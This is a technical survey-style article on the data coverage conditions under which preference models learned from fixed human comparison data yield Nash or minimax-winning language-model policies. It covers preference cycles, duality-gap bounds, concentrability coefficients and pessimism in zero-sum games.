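# Data coverage conditions for learning Nash-winning policies from fixed preference data

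## Background: preference games, minimax winners and fixed datasets

Developers of language models collect human preferences as comparisons, in which an annotator reads a prompt and two candidate responses and marks the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train on such data, uses the comparisons to fit a reward model that gives each response a single score, then trains the language model to write responses that score highly. Nash learning from human feedback instead models the comparisons directly and seeks a policy, or way of responding, that no other policy beats on average. Often the comparisons were collected earlier and developers cannot gather more. Coverage conditions then specify which responses the dataset must contain, and how often, for good predictions of human choices to lead to a policy that is hard to beat.

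### From comparisons to a preference function

A policy π, such as a language model, gives a probability distribution over responses for each prompt x. A rule that always gives response A is also a policy. Let P(a ≻ b | x) be the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers response a to response b given prompt x. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, estimate this probability by supervised learning. Their preference model takes the prompt and both responses as input and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Training with a cross-entropy loss raises that number when the annotator picked the first response and lowers it when the annotator picked the second.

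The mathematics is tidier on a scale centred at zero. The preference function is

ℓ(x, a, b) = 2P(a ≻ b | x) − 1,

which lies between −1 and 1. A value of 0 means an even match, and a value of 1/3 means that a wins two comparisons in three. The true function is ℓ* and the learned one is ℓ̂. One response's advantage is the other's disadvantage, so ℓ(x, a, b) = −ℓ(x, b, a), a property with the name skew-symmetry, and every response ties with itself. For two policies, ℓ(π, π′) is the average of ℓ(x, a, b) when x comes from the distribution of prompts, a from π and b from π′. It is skew-symmetric too.

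A general preference function need have no other structure. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, adds a good deal more. It supposes that each response has a reward r(x, a) and that

P(a ≻ b | x) = exp(r(x, a)) / (exp(r(x, a)) + exp(r(x, b))).

In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that one option beats another depends only on the difference in their rewards. An option whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins 88%. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes, most theoretical work turns rewards into choice probabilities through some fixed function of this kind, which forces preferences to be transitive. If a usually beats b and b usually beats c, then a must usually beat c.

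### A cycle that no reward can express

Take one prompt with three possible responses, A, B and C, and three equally large groups of annotators. The first group ranks them A, B, C from best to worst, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two groups out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. In terms of ℓ*, with the row response against the column response:

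| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| B | −1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| C | 1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |

A reward that agreed with this table would need r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A), which no three numbers satisfy. Replacing the Bradley-Terry formula with another increasing function of the reward difference does not help, because it would require the same three inequalities. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to a large, evenly spread sample of these comparisons gives all three responses equal rewards, since each wins half of its comparisons with the other two. The model then predicts a probability of 1/2 for every pair, so every policy is optimal under it, including "always A", which loses to C two-thirds of the time.

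Munos and colleagues obtain the same cycle from a slightly different population, then make one type of annotator slightly rarer. A reward fitted to the altered population scores one response slightly above the others, and the policy that maximizes this reward always gives that response. An equally small change in the opposite direction moves all of the probability to a different response.

Psychologists have long disputed whether individual people can have cyclic preferences. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, cite Amos Tversky's 1969 experiments as evidence that they can, while Munos and colleagues leave the question open. The example does not depend on the answer, since each of its three groups has a consistent ranking and the cycle appears only in the aggregate. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, make the same point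 about populations of users and add that comparison problems in which no single option beats all the others arise regularly in practice. Their motivating cases are web search and recommendation, so this is indirect evidence about how common cycles are among comparisons of language-model responses.

### The minimax winner

With no reward to maximize, "best policy" needs another definition. A minimax winner is a policy that no other policy beats on average: ℓ*(π, π′) ≥ 0 for every opponent π′. In the cycle, suppose a policy gives A, B and C with probabilities w_A, w_B and w_C. Reading down the columns of the table, its advantage is

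- (w_C − w_B)/3 against "always A",
- (w_A − w_C)/3 against "always B",
- (w_B − w_A)/3 against "always C".

These three numbers sum to zero, so if none is negative, all must be zero. This gives w_A = w_B = w_C = 1/3. The uniform mixture is therefore the unique minimax winner, and it ties with every opponent.

The margins in a cycle need not be equal. Suppose A beats B by p, B beats C by q and C beats A by s, all positive and on the ℓ scale. The same calculation gives A, B and C weights in the proportion q : s : p, so each response's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two. This is why the winner in the tilted population of Munos and colleagues changes smoothly when one annotator type becomes rarer by ε (a small number in their example, unrelated to the prediction error ε below). The weights move from one third each to 1/3 + ε/2 for two responses and 1/3 − ε for the third.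 The proportion also means that a mistake about B against C changes how often the learner should give A, even though A is not in that comparison.

A minimax winner always exists if policies can randomize. Comparing two policies under ℓ* is a zero-sum game in which each player picks a policy. By von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem, the game has the same value whichever player commits first. Swapping the players flips the sign of the payoff but leaves the game unchanged, so the value equals its own negative and must be zero. A policy that guarantees this value at least ties with every other policy. When both players use it, neither gains by switching, so they are at a Nash equilibrium.

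Social choice theorists, who study how to turn many people's rankings into one decision, developed the idea of a minimax winner from Germain Kreweras's 1965 work onwards. Wang and colleagues note that the field also calls it "maximal lotteries". Dudík and colleagues introduced it to learning from comparisons as the "von Neumann winner" and extended it from single options to policies that respond to a context. Munos and colleagues applied it to language models, with an experiment on text summarization. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) adopted the name "minimax winner" and proved that training a single policy against itself can find one, without separately training a second player. They motivate the method partly by language-model training but test it on simulated control tasks.

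Dudík and colleagues also give a reason to prefer this definition to simpler ones, which matters when many responses are near-copies of each other. One alternative, the Copeland winner, is the response that wins the most pairwise contests. In the cycle, all three responses tie. If an exact duplicate of B is added, A wins two contests and every other response wins one, so A becomes the Copeland winner although no annotator's preferences have changed. The minimax winner still gives B's text a total probability of one third, however that probability is split between the two copies.

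### The duality gap

A learner with finite data will find a minimax winner only approximately. The duality gap measures how far its policy π̂ falls short:

DG(π̂) = max over π of ℓ*(π, π̂) − min over π of ℓ*(π̂, π).

The first term is the advantage of the strongest opponent over π̂. The second is the worst result that π̂ obtains. Skew-symmetry makes them two descriptions of one quantity: ℓ*(π̂, π) = −ℓ*(π, π̂), so the minimum in the second term equals minus the maximum in the first, and

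DG(π̂) = 2 · max over π of ℓ*(π, π̂).

The gap is twice the best opponent's advantage. It is at most 2, and it is never negative because an opponent can always tie by playing π̂ itself. If the gap is g, the best opponent wins with probability 1/2 + g/4. In the cycle, "always A" loses to C by 1/3, so its gap is 2/3. A policy that gives A half the time and B half the time has a gap of 1/3, because its strongest opponent, "always A", has an advantage of 1/6. The uniform mixture has a gap of zero.

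When a fixed policy π̂ is compared with all possible policies, its strongest opponent can be deterministic. For each prompt, this opponent can always give the response with the largest average advantage against π̂. The data policy may almost never have produced that response.

Papers measure the duality gap differently. Wang and colleagues define it with win probabilities, which halves it, so 0.1 on their scale is 0.2 on the ℓ scale. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) also uses win probabilities, so the two players' payoffs add up to 1 instead of 0. Dudík and colleagues bound only the policy's worst result, so their tolerance is half the duality gap.

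### Learning from a fixed dataset

In the offline setting, the learner receives only n labelled pairs. For each pair, a prompt comes from a fixed distribution, two responses a and b come from a data policy π_data, and the label is one annotator's choice, so it is random whenever annotators disagree. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the data policy is also the reference policy, the model from which preference training starts. *Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) allows the two responses to come from different policies. In both cases, the learner cannot choose which responses the annotators compare. Dudík and colleagues, by contrast, let the learner choose both responses in each comparison during an exploration phase, so a learner unsure about C could request more comparisons with C.

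The standard analysis fits ℓ̂ by least squares. Code the label as z = 1 if the annotator chose a and z = −1 if the annotator chose b. The average of z for a given pair is exactly ℓ*(x, a, b). From a class of candidate functions, all of them skew-symmetric, the learner picks the one with the smallest sum of (ℓ(x, a, b) − z)² over the dataset. Its accuracy is the in-distribution loss

ε² = average of (ℓ̂(x, a, b) − ℓ*(x, a, b))² over prompts x and pairs a, b from the data policy.

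If the class is finite and contains ℓ*, then with probability at least 1 − δ, ε² is at most of order log(class size/δ)/n. Zhang and colleagues rely on this standard result and note that other complexity measures can replace the class size when the class is infinite. With a million candidates, δ = 0.01 and 100,000 comparisons, the bound on ε² is about 0.00018, ignoring a constant factor, so the bound on ε, the typical error in ℓ̂, is about 0.014. Ten times as many comparisons would cut the bound on ε by a factor of only about three, because it shrinks with the square root of n.

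Taken literally, the count gives no useful bound for a large neural network. A billion parameters of 16 bits each allow 2 to the power of 16 billion different functions, and the logarithm of that number, about 11 billion, exceeds the size of any human preference dataset. The theorems that build on the bound are still informative because they show what follows from a given ε². Held-out comparisons also give some evidence about the size of ε². The expected squared error in predicting a fresh label equals ε² plus a noise term, the average of 1 − ℓ*², which no model can remove. A lower held-out loss therefore means a lower ε², even though the noise term is not directly observable.

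The condition that the class contains ℓ* is called realizability, and without it more data may not help. For example, take the Bradley-Terry class on the three-response cycle, with a data policy that gives each response a third of the time. Two thirds of the sampled pairs then contain two different responses, and on each of those the best Bradley-Terry fit predicts 0 where the truth is plus or minus 1/3. The loss stays at 2/3 × 1/9, or about 0.074, for any n. Even with realizability, the data may not be enough to identify ℓ*, because two functions in the class can agree on every pair that the data policy produces and disagree on all the rest, and least squares cannot distinguish them.

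Munos and colleagues argue that a preference model depends much less on the data distribution than a reward model does, because a preference model takes both responses as input, while a reward model takes one and implicitly compares it with the responses in its training data. With infinite data, their argument is correct for every pair of responses that the data policies can produce. They concede that with finite data, how well the model fits a given pair depends on how many comparisons in the dataset are close to that pair.

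That concession allows a model with small prediction error to produce a poor policy. Suppose, in the cycle, that the data policy gives A and B 49.5% of the time each and C only 1% of the time, and that ℓ̂ is exactly right except on A against C, where it has the wrong sign and predicts that A wins by 1/3. Such pairs make up about 1% of the data and the squared error on each is 4/9, so ε² is about 0.0044. Under ℓ̂, A beats both other responses, so the learner's minimax winner is "always A". In truth C beats that policy two times in three, for a duality gap of 2/3. If the data policy instead gives C only 0.1% of the time and splits the rest evenly between A and B, the same mistake makes ε² about ten times smaller but leaves the gap unchanged.

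The two quantities average over different pairs of responses. In ε, both responses come from the data policy, while in the duality gap, one comes from π̂ and the other from the opponent that does best against it. The two averages are usually related through a concentrability coefficient, which bounds how much more likely a response, or pair of responses, is under a policy than under the data. But the learner can't know the strongest opponent in advance, because it depends on the policy the learner ends up with. This raises the question of which policies must have a bounded coefficient for a small ε to guarantee a small gap.

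## All-policy coverage: the first bound from prediction error to duality gap

The safest assumption is that the dataset covers every policy the learner or an opponent might use. A small ε then guarantees a small duality gap, and the proof takes only a few lines. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, where a learner trains on a fixed record of decisions and rewards, had long made the same assumption for problems with a single decision-maker.

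### An assumption from offline reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually involves a sequence of decisions, where each action affects which situation the learner faces next. Liu and colleagues, in *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020), state the standard assumption for such problems, which is that no policy can make any combination of situation and action more than C times as likely as it is in the data. Xie and Jiang, in *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* (2020), trace their version of the coefficient C to a 2003 paper by Rémi Munos, who later led the work on Nash learning from human feedback.

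Some assumption of this kind is necessary, because no algorithm can learn the value of an action that never appears in the data. Chen and Jiang, in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2019), regard that failure as trivial, because it depends on a bad choice of data, and they prove that learning can be intractable even with the best possible data distribution. Their example is a tree of decisions in which every leaf gives a reward half the time, except one that gives it slightly more often. Finding that leaf takes a number of samples that grows exponentially with the depth of the tree. The coefficient C also grows exponentially, so assuming a moderate C excludes the tree. A language model follows a path through a similar tree when it writes a response one token at a time.

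The assumption is still stronger than many problems require. Liu and colleagues give an example with two actions, a good one that is common in the data and a bad one that is rare. Learning to take the good action is easy, but C must be large enough to cover the policy that always takes the bad one. *Single-policy* concentrability, which *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as a much weaker assumption, requires coverage of only an optimal policy. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, list the choice between all-policy and single-policy coverage among the basic assumptions of the theory.

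A language model that answers one prompt takes a single action, namely the whole response, which makes the assumption simpler. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for $f$-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) defines the all-policy coefficient for such one-step problems as

C = max over π, x and a of π(a | x) / π_data(a | x),

where π ranges over the policy class.

### Deriving the bound

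If the learner solves the learned game exactly, then π̂ is a minimax winner of ℓ̂, and its true duality gap satisfies the following bound.

1. DG(π̂) = 2 · max over π of ℓ*(π, π̂), by the skew-symmetry of ℓ*.
2. This equals 2 · max over π of [ℓ*(π, π̂) − ℓ̂(π, π̂) + ℓ̂(π, π̂)], which adds and subtracts the same term.
3. This is at most 2 · max over π of [ℓ*(π, π̂) − ℓ̂(π, π̂)]. No policy beats π̂ under ℓ̂, so the term ℓ̂(π, π̂) is never positive and dropping it cannot lower the total.
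4. This is at most 2 · max over π of E|ℓ*(x, a, b) − ℓ̂(x, a, b)|, where a comes from π and b from π̂, because an average error cannot exceed the average size of the error.

The learner has no sample of pairs from π and π̂, so the last step relates this error to the error on the data. An average absolute error is at most the square root of the average squared error. The squared error on pairs from π and π̂ equals a reweighted average over data pairs:

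E over (π, π̂) of (ℓ* − ℓ̂)² = E over data pairs of [π(a | x)/π_data(a | x)] · [π̂(b | x)/π_data(b | x)] · (ℓ* − ℓ̂)².

This reweighting is a change of measure. Each ratio is at most C, so the right-hand side is at most C²ε². Taking the square root and putting the result into step 4 gives

DG(π̂) ≤ 2Cε.

The proof uses coverage only in the reweighting step, once for each response in the pair. It requires a bound on the ratio for both π̂ and its strongest opponent. Because neither policy is known in advance, the proof assumes this bound for every policy.

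Step 3 assumes that π̂ solves the learned game exactly. If training stops early and some policy still beats π̂ by g/2 under ℓ̂, the bound becomes g + 2Cε. Step 3 also uses the skew-symmetry of ℓ̂, which makes the value of the learned game zero. Realizability helps make ε small, but the inequality holds without it. The argument also assumes that prompts have the same distribution in training and in use, since otherwise the reweighting would need a ratio for prompts as well.

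The number of comparisons needed grows with the square of C. The examples here assume a million candidate functions and δ = 0.01, as before, and leave out constant factors. If the data contain three responses equally often, C is 3, and about 66,000 comparisons guarantee a gap of at most 0.1. If C is 1,000, the same guarantee requires about 7.4 billion.

### Three ways to measure coverage

The largest density ratio can exaggerate how badly the data cover a policy. Suppose a policy gives some response 1% of the time, the data policy gives it 0.001% of the time, and both give one other response the rest of the time. The largest ratio is 1,000, although the policy rarely gives the response in question. Huang and colleagues average the ratio over the policy's own responses instead:

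C^π = E over x, and a from π, of π(a | x) / π_data(a | x).

In this example, C^π is about 11. This average equals 1 plus twice the chi-squared divergence, a measure of distance between π and the data policy that penalizes large ratios heavily. With one prompt, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds the gap by 2√(C^π · C^π̂) · ε, where π is the strongest opponent of π̂. With several prompts, the bound averages the product C^π · C^π̂ over prompts before taking the square root. A badly covered prompt that users rarely send therefore raises this bound less than it raises one based on the largest ratio.

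Neither measure takes account of what the learner already knows about preferences. A comparison of A with B may also carry information about C if the candidate functions link the two. Zhang and colleagues capture this with the D² divergence, which they define for a class of payoff functions on pairs of actions:

D²(x, a, b) = max over g and h in the class of (g(x, a, b) − h(x, a, b))² / E over data pairs of (g − h)².

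The numerator is the disagreement between two candidates on one pair, and the denominator is their average disagreement on the data. If both ℓ* and ℓ̂ belong to the class, the squared error on a pair is at most D² for that pair times ε², so this inequality does depend on realizability. The bound on the gap becomes 2√(average D²) · ε, where D² is averaged over pairs from π̂ and its strongest opponent.

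In the three-response cycle, suppose the learner knows that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by the same margin t, but does not know t, which may be negative. The data policy gives A and B half the time each and never gives C. Any policy that gives C therefore has an infinite density ratio and an infinite C^π. But comparisons of A with B reveal t, which determines every other comparison. Half of the data pairs contain two different responses, so D² is 2 for every such pair, and the gap is at most 2√2 · ε. This bound can hold with equality. If the true margin t is positive and the learned margin is zero, "always A" is a minimax winner of ℓ̂, and C beats it by t. The gap is 2t and ε is t/√2, so the bound is also 2t.

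| Coverage measure | Bound on the gap | A case where it is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio, C | 2Cε | Some policy in the class gives a response that the data never contain |
| Chi-squared form, C^π (one prompt) | 2√(C^π · C^π̂) · ε | π̂ or its strongest opponent gives such a response |
| D² divergence | 2√(average D²) · ε | Two candidate functions agree on all data pairs and differ on a pair from π̂ and its opponent |

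D² is not always the smallest. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) gives examples in both directions for rewards that are linear in their parameters. D² can stay constant while the density ratio grows without limit, even with two parameters, and it can exceed the density ratio by a factor of order d when there are d parameters. The excess arises because the worst two functions in D² are chosen separately at each point. For example, with K equally common prompts and no restriction on the preference function, two candidate functions can disagree about one pair of responses at one prompt and nowhere else. D² for that pair is then K/(2 · π_data(a | x) · π_data(b | x)), which grows with the number of prompts, although no single ℓ̂ with a fixed ε could make the worst possible error at all K prompts.

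### The price of covering every response

If the policy class contains every deterministic policy, one of them always gives the response that is rarest in the data. Its density ratio is 1 divided by the probability of that response, and no policy has a larger one. So

C = 1 / (min over x and a of π_data(a | x)).

At a given prompt, the chi-squared form has the same maximum, since a deterministic policy has only one ratio to average. C is smallest when the data policy gives every response equal probability, and it then equals the number of responses. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token responses, so C is at least about 10⁴⁷ for any data policy. The bound 2Cε is therefore below the maximum gap of 2 only if ε is below about 10⁻⁴⁷.

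A smaller policy class has a smaller C, but the guarantee applies only to opponents inside the class. D² may also be much smaller than these numbers suggest if the learner can generalize from common responses to rare ones. It is hard to say how much generalization helps with a large neural network, because a flexible network may be able to change its predictions about rare responses while barely changing its predictions on the data.

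### An overrated response and a missed opponent

A smaller example shows what goes wrong without coverage. Suppose that for one prompt the data policy gives A 50% of the time, B 49.9% and C 0.1%. A beats B two times in three, and ℓ̂ predicts this exactly. C always loses to A and B, but ℓ̂ predicts that it always wins. The prediction is therefore wrong by 2 on the ℓ scale whenever C is compared with A or B. Such comparisons make up 2 × 0.001 × 0.999 of the data, or about 0.2%, so ε² is 4 × 0.001998, or about 0.008. The learner's minimax winner is "always C", which has a duality gap of 2, the maximum. The data policy has a gap of only about 0.33.

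Here the coefficient C is 1,000 and ε is about 0.089, so the bound 2Cε is about 179 and guarantees nothing. The chi-squared form gives 8 when the opponent is "always A", which is much closer to the true gap but also guarantees nothing.

In the opposite case, response C always wins, but ℓ̂ predicts that it always loses. The loss is still about 0.008. The learner now always gives A. That response makes up half the data, and ℓ̂ predicts its margin over B exactly. An opponent that always gives C beats the learner every time, and the gap is again 2.

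When ℓ̂ overrates a poorly covered response, the learner switches to it. A developer could notice this by checking how often the chosen response appears in the dataset, and a learner that stayed with common responses would avoid the mistake. When ℓ̂ underrates a poorly covered opponent, this check would not reveal the error, because the learner's own response is well covered. The chi-squared bound is the same in both cases because one policy has a coefficient of 2 and the other has a coefficient of 1,000.

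More data would correct either mistake. Among 1,000 comparisons, about two would be between C and another response, and there is a 14% chance that none would be. Among 10,000, there would be about twenty, and each would contradict ℓ̂. If the data policy instead never gives C and splits its responses evenly between A and B, ε is exactly zero whichever way ℓ̂ is wrong about C. The gap can still be 2, and no number of further comparisons from that policy would correct the mistake.

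### Why pairs cost more than rewards

General preferences make the bound more sensitive to coverage than rewards do. For Bradley-Terry preferences, Huang and colleagues show that the reward of the learned policy π̂ falls below that of a comparison policy π by at most order √(C^π + C^π̂) · ε, where ε is now the error in predicted reward differences. They add that this bound is tight for methods that do not guard against uncertainty. The coefficients add because the reward difference between π and π̂ splits into two parts, one between π and the data policy and one between the data policy and π̂. In each part, only one of the two responses comes from outside the data distribution. A general preference function does not split in this way, so the coefficients multiply. If both are 1,000, the factor multiplying ε is about 45 for rewards and 1,000 for general preferences.

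This larger factor reflects a real difficulty. Suppose the data policy gives responses A and B 49.9% of the time each, and C and D 0.1% each. C always beats A and B, but D always beats C. The learned function is right about everything except that it predicts C always beats D. The learner therefore always gives C and loses every time to an opponent that always gives D, so the gap is 2. Only two in a million comparisons are between C and D, so ε² is only 0.000008. In a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, C and D would each appear about 200 times, but with 82% probability they would never appear together. With C now denoting the coverage coefficient, the bound 2Cε is about 5.7, within a factor of three of the true gap. If responses C and D become rarer still, ε shrinks in proportion to their probability while the gap stays at 2, so no general bound for this learner can replace the coefficient C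 with √C.

### REBEL's theorem for general preferences

A learner that can collect fresh responses during training needs only one of the two reweightings. In *REBEL*, Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024) train a policy by solving a series of regression problems. They develop the algorithm mainly for rewards, but an appendix extends it to general preferences. In each round, the score of a response is its average advantage over the current policy π_t. The algorithm draws one response from π_t and another from a base distribution μ, which can be an existing dataset. It then fits the next policy so that the difference between the two responses' changes in log-probability predicts the difference in their scores. It returns an equal mixture of the policies from all T rounds.

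The theorem assumes that the mean squared error of this regression is at most e² in every round. (Gao and colleagues write ε for the squared error itself.) It also assumes that C is finite for μ, over all policies. With a suitable learning rate, and a uniform policy at the start,

DG(π̂) ≤ 4M · √(ln N / T) + 2 · √(10C) · e,

where N is the number of possible responses and M bounds the size of the fitted advantages. The proof first bounds what an opponent could gain if the fitted scores were exact. That part shrinks with more rounds and grows only slowly with the number of responses. The proof then adds the error in the scores on the opponent's responses, which requires a change of measure from μ to the opponent. Because the opponent can be any policy, C must cover all of them.

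The coefficient appears under a square root because the other response comes from π_t itself and needs no reweighting. With C = 1,000 and a mean squared error of one in a million, the second term is 0.2, while 2Cε for the same squared error is 2. The two errors are not interchangeable, however, because REBEL's regression uses preferences for new responses from π_t, which a fixed set of human comparisons cannot supply. A developer could instead query a preference model fitted to old comparisons, but the theorem would then bound the gap in the learned game. That gap is g in the earlier bound g + 2Cε, so the full dependence on C returns through the 2Cε term.

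For rewards, Gao and colleagues prove a guarantee against any policy that μ covers, and the bound depends only on that policy's coefficient. If μ misses an excellent response, the guarantee doesn't apply to policies that give it. The duality gap includes every opponent, so a bound on it can't leave out poorly covered responses in this way. Gao and colleagues call their condition for general preferences "much stronger" than single-policy coverage and conjecture that they need it because the setting is more general. They leave open which condition is necessary, but they cite earlier work on zero-sum games showing that covering the equilibrium alone is not enough. That work proposed unilateral concentrability, which requires the data to also cover the equilibrium paired with every possible opponent.

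## 2021 to 2023: covering the equilibrium is not enough in zero-sum games

The proof of the bound 2Cε requires coverage of every policy partly because the learner may choose any of them. With a single decision-maker, a learner can avoid this requirement by being cautious about options that the data barely cover. In 2022 two groups of researchers applied the same caution to zero-sum games and found that it works only if the data cover much more than the equilibrium.

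### Pessimism with one decision-maker

Suppose each response a to a prompt has a reward r(a). The learner has an estimate r̂(a) and a margin Γ(a) such that, with high probability, |r̂(a) − r(a)| ≤ Γ(a) for every response. The margin is small for a response with many ratings and large for one with few. A greedy learner picks the response with the highest estimate. A pessimistic learner picks the response â with the highest value of r̂(a) − Γ(a), which is the lowest reward that the margin allows. For any other response a,

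r(â) ≥ r̂(â) − Γ(â) ≥ r̂(a) − Γ(a) ≥ r(a) − 2Γ(a).

The outer inequalities follow from the margins, and the middle one holds because â has the highest pessimistic score. So â falls short of a by at most 2Γ(a), and this bound doesn't depend on any other margin, including that of â. The bound holds for all responses a simultaneously, so, as Jiang and Xie point out, a learner with few ratings of the best response still does nearly as well as any good response with many ratings.

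For example, suppose annotators have rated response A 10,000 times, with 70% of ratings positive, and response B only four times, with all four positive. B's true rate is 50%, so four positive ratings out of four would happen by chance one time in sixteen. The greedy learner picks B and loses 0.2. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives margins of about 0.015 for A and 0.74 for B at 95% confidence. The pessimistic learner subtracts these margins, which gives scores of 0.685 for A and 0.26 for B, so it picks A.

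Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call the greedy learner's mistake a spurious correlation. They split a learner's shortfall into an error on the policy it chooses, an error on the optimal policy and an optimization error. Pessimism removes the first error, because the learner never overestimates the policy it chooses, but the error on the optimal policy remains. If B's true rate were 90%, the pessimistic learner would still pick A, and four ratings would be too few to show reliably that B is better. For problems with a linear structure, Jin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

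A language model has too many possible responses for each to have its own margin. *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies the principle to whole policies instead. The learner keeps every candidate function consistent with the data (the version space) and scores a policy by the lowest value any of these functions gives it.

### Two games that the data cannot distinguish

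In a game, the payoff of an action depends on what the opponent does. Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, study games in which two players choose actions at the same time over H steps. The actions determine both the payoff and the next situation. The row player wants a high total payoff and the column player a low one. The learner must return a policy for each player, μ̂ and ν̂, and their duality gap is

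max over μ of r(μ, ν̂) − min over ν of r(μ̂, ν).

A preference game is the special case with one step, the same responses for both players and a skew-symmetric payoff.

A dataset covers a pair of policies if every combination of situation and actions that the pair can produce has a positive probability in the data. With (μ*, ν*) for an equilibrium, Cui and Du compare three assumptions:

- Single-strategy concentration: the data cover (μ*, ν*).
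- Unilateral concentration: the data cover (μ*, ν) and (μ, ν*) for every μ and ν.
- Uniform concentration: the data cover every combination of situation and actions.

Uniform concentration implies unilateral concentration, which implies single-strategy concentration. With one decision-maker, the equivalent of single-strategy concentration is enough for pessimism to work. Cui and Du use two games with two actions per player to show that this is not enough in the zero-sum setting. The tables give the row player's payoffs.

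Game 1:

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| a₂ | 0 | 0.75 |

Game 2:

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| a₂ | 1 | 0.75 |

In Game 1, b₁ is better than b₂ for the column player whatever the row player does. The row player's best reply to b₁ is a₁, so the only equilibrium is (a₁, b₁). In Game 2, a₂ is always better than a₁ for the row player, and the column player's best reply to a₂ is b₂, so the only equilibrium is (a₂, b₂).

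The dataset contains (a₁, b₁), (a₁, b₂) and (a₂, b₂) equally often but never (a₂, b₁). It therefore covers the equilibrium of both games. But the games differ only in the payoff of (a₂, b₁), so they produce identical data and any algorithm must treat them identically.

Let p be the probability that the learner's row policy gives to a₁, and q the probability that its column policy gives to b₁. In Game 1, an opponent who plays a₁ against the column policy gets 0.5 − 0.25q, and an opponent who plays b₁ against the row policy holds it to 0.25p. In Game 2, an opponent who plays a₂ gets 0.75 + 0.25q, and one who plays b₂ holds the row policy to 0.75 − 0.25p. Subtracting gives

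- gap in Game 1 ≥ 0.5 − 0.25(p + q),
- gap in Game 2 ≥ 0.25(p + q).

The two lower bounds sum to 0.5, so the gap is at least 0.25 in one of the games, however large the dataset is. Choosing p = q = 1/2 gives a gap of exactly 0.25 in both games, so 0.25 is the smallest gap any algorithm can guarantee. These payoffs run from 0 to 1, so a gap of 0.25 corresponds to 0.5 on the ℓ scale, where the maximum is 2.

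Pessimism does worse than mixing here. A pessimistic row player assumes that the missing payoff is 0 and plays a₁, while a pessimistic column player assumes that it is 1 and plays b₂. Because they assume different payoffs, the pair (a₁, b₂) has a gap of 0.5 in both games.

With one decision-maker, the learner can ignore an action that the data don't cover. In a game, (a₁, b₁) is an equilibrium only if the row player can't gain by switching to a₂, so the learner needs to know the payoff of (a₂, b₁), even though the players don't choose that pair at equilibrium.

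Cui and Du use these games to prove a theorem about datasets that come very close to unilateral concentration. At most one deterministic policy may have an uncovered pairing with the equilibrium. For every other deterministic policy, the pairing may be at most 2A + 2B times as likely as in the data, where A and B are the two players' numbers of actions. In the two games above, this limit is 8 and the actual ratio is 3, so the failure comes from a single missing pair. They extend the example to any number of actions by adding rows with a constant payoff of 0 and columns with a constant payoff of 1, which neither player wants to use.

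Zhong, Xiong and colleagues (2022) reached the same conclusion at about the same time in *Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration*, using two games in which each player has three actions and payoffs run from −1 to 1. The equilibrium is (a₂, b₂) in one game and (a₃, b₃) in the other. The dataset contains only these two action pairs, and each pays 0 in both games. For any pair of policies, the gaps in the two games sum to at least 2, so at least one gap is 1 or more.

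Neither pair of games consists of preference games. In Zhong and colleagues' example, changing one entry in each table would make both games skew-symmetric, but the dataset would then contain only comparisons of a response with itself, which carry no information. The examples therefore left open whether single-policy coverage also fails with realistic preference data. It does fail, as a small preference game shows.

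Suppose A and B tie, and the data policy gives each of them half the time and never gives C. In one game, C always beats B but loses to A by 1/2 on the ℓ scale, so "always A" is a minimax winner. In the other game, A and B swap roles, so "always B" is a minimax winner. The data cover a winner of each game but cannot distinguish the two games. If the learner gives C with probability w, C's advantages over it in the two games add up to (1 − w)/2, so at least one of them is (1 − w)/4 or more. The covered winner also beats the learner by w/2 in each game. The larger of (1 − w)/4 and w/2 is never below 1/6, so the duality gap is at least 1/3 in one of the games, however large the dataset is.

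### Measuring unilateral coverage

The coefficient for unilateral coverage works like the all-policy coefficient C but keeps one player at equilibrium. Let ρ(a, b | x) be the probability that the data contain actions a and b in situation x. For a game with one step,

C* is the largest value that either μ*(a | x)ν(b | x)/ρ(a, b | x) or μ(a | x)ν*(b | x)/ρ(a, b | x) takes over all x, a, b, μ and ν.

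If the game has several equilibria, C* is the smallest of their coefficients. Cui and Du call C* the unilateral concentrability. The learner doesn't need to know its value.

In a typical preference dataset, both responses are sampled independently from the same data policy, so ρ(a, b | x) = π_data(a | x) · π_data(b | x). The opponent can be a policy that always gives the rarest response. For a single prompt, C* is therefore the minimax winner's own largest density ratio multiplied by C, while the coefficient for covering every pair of policies is C².

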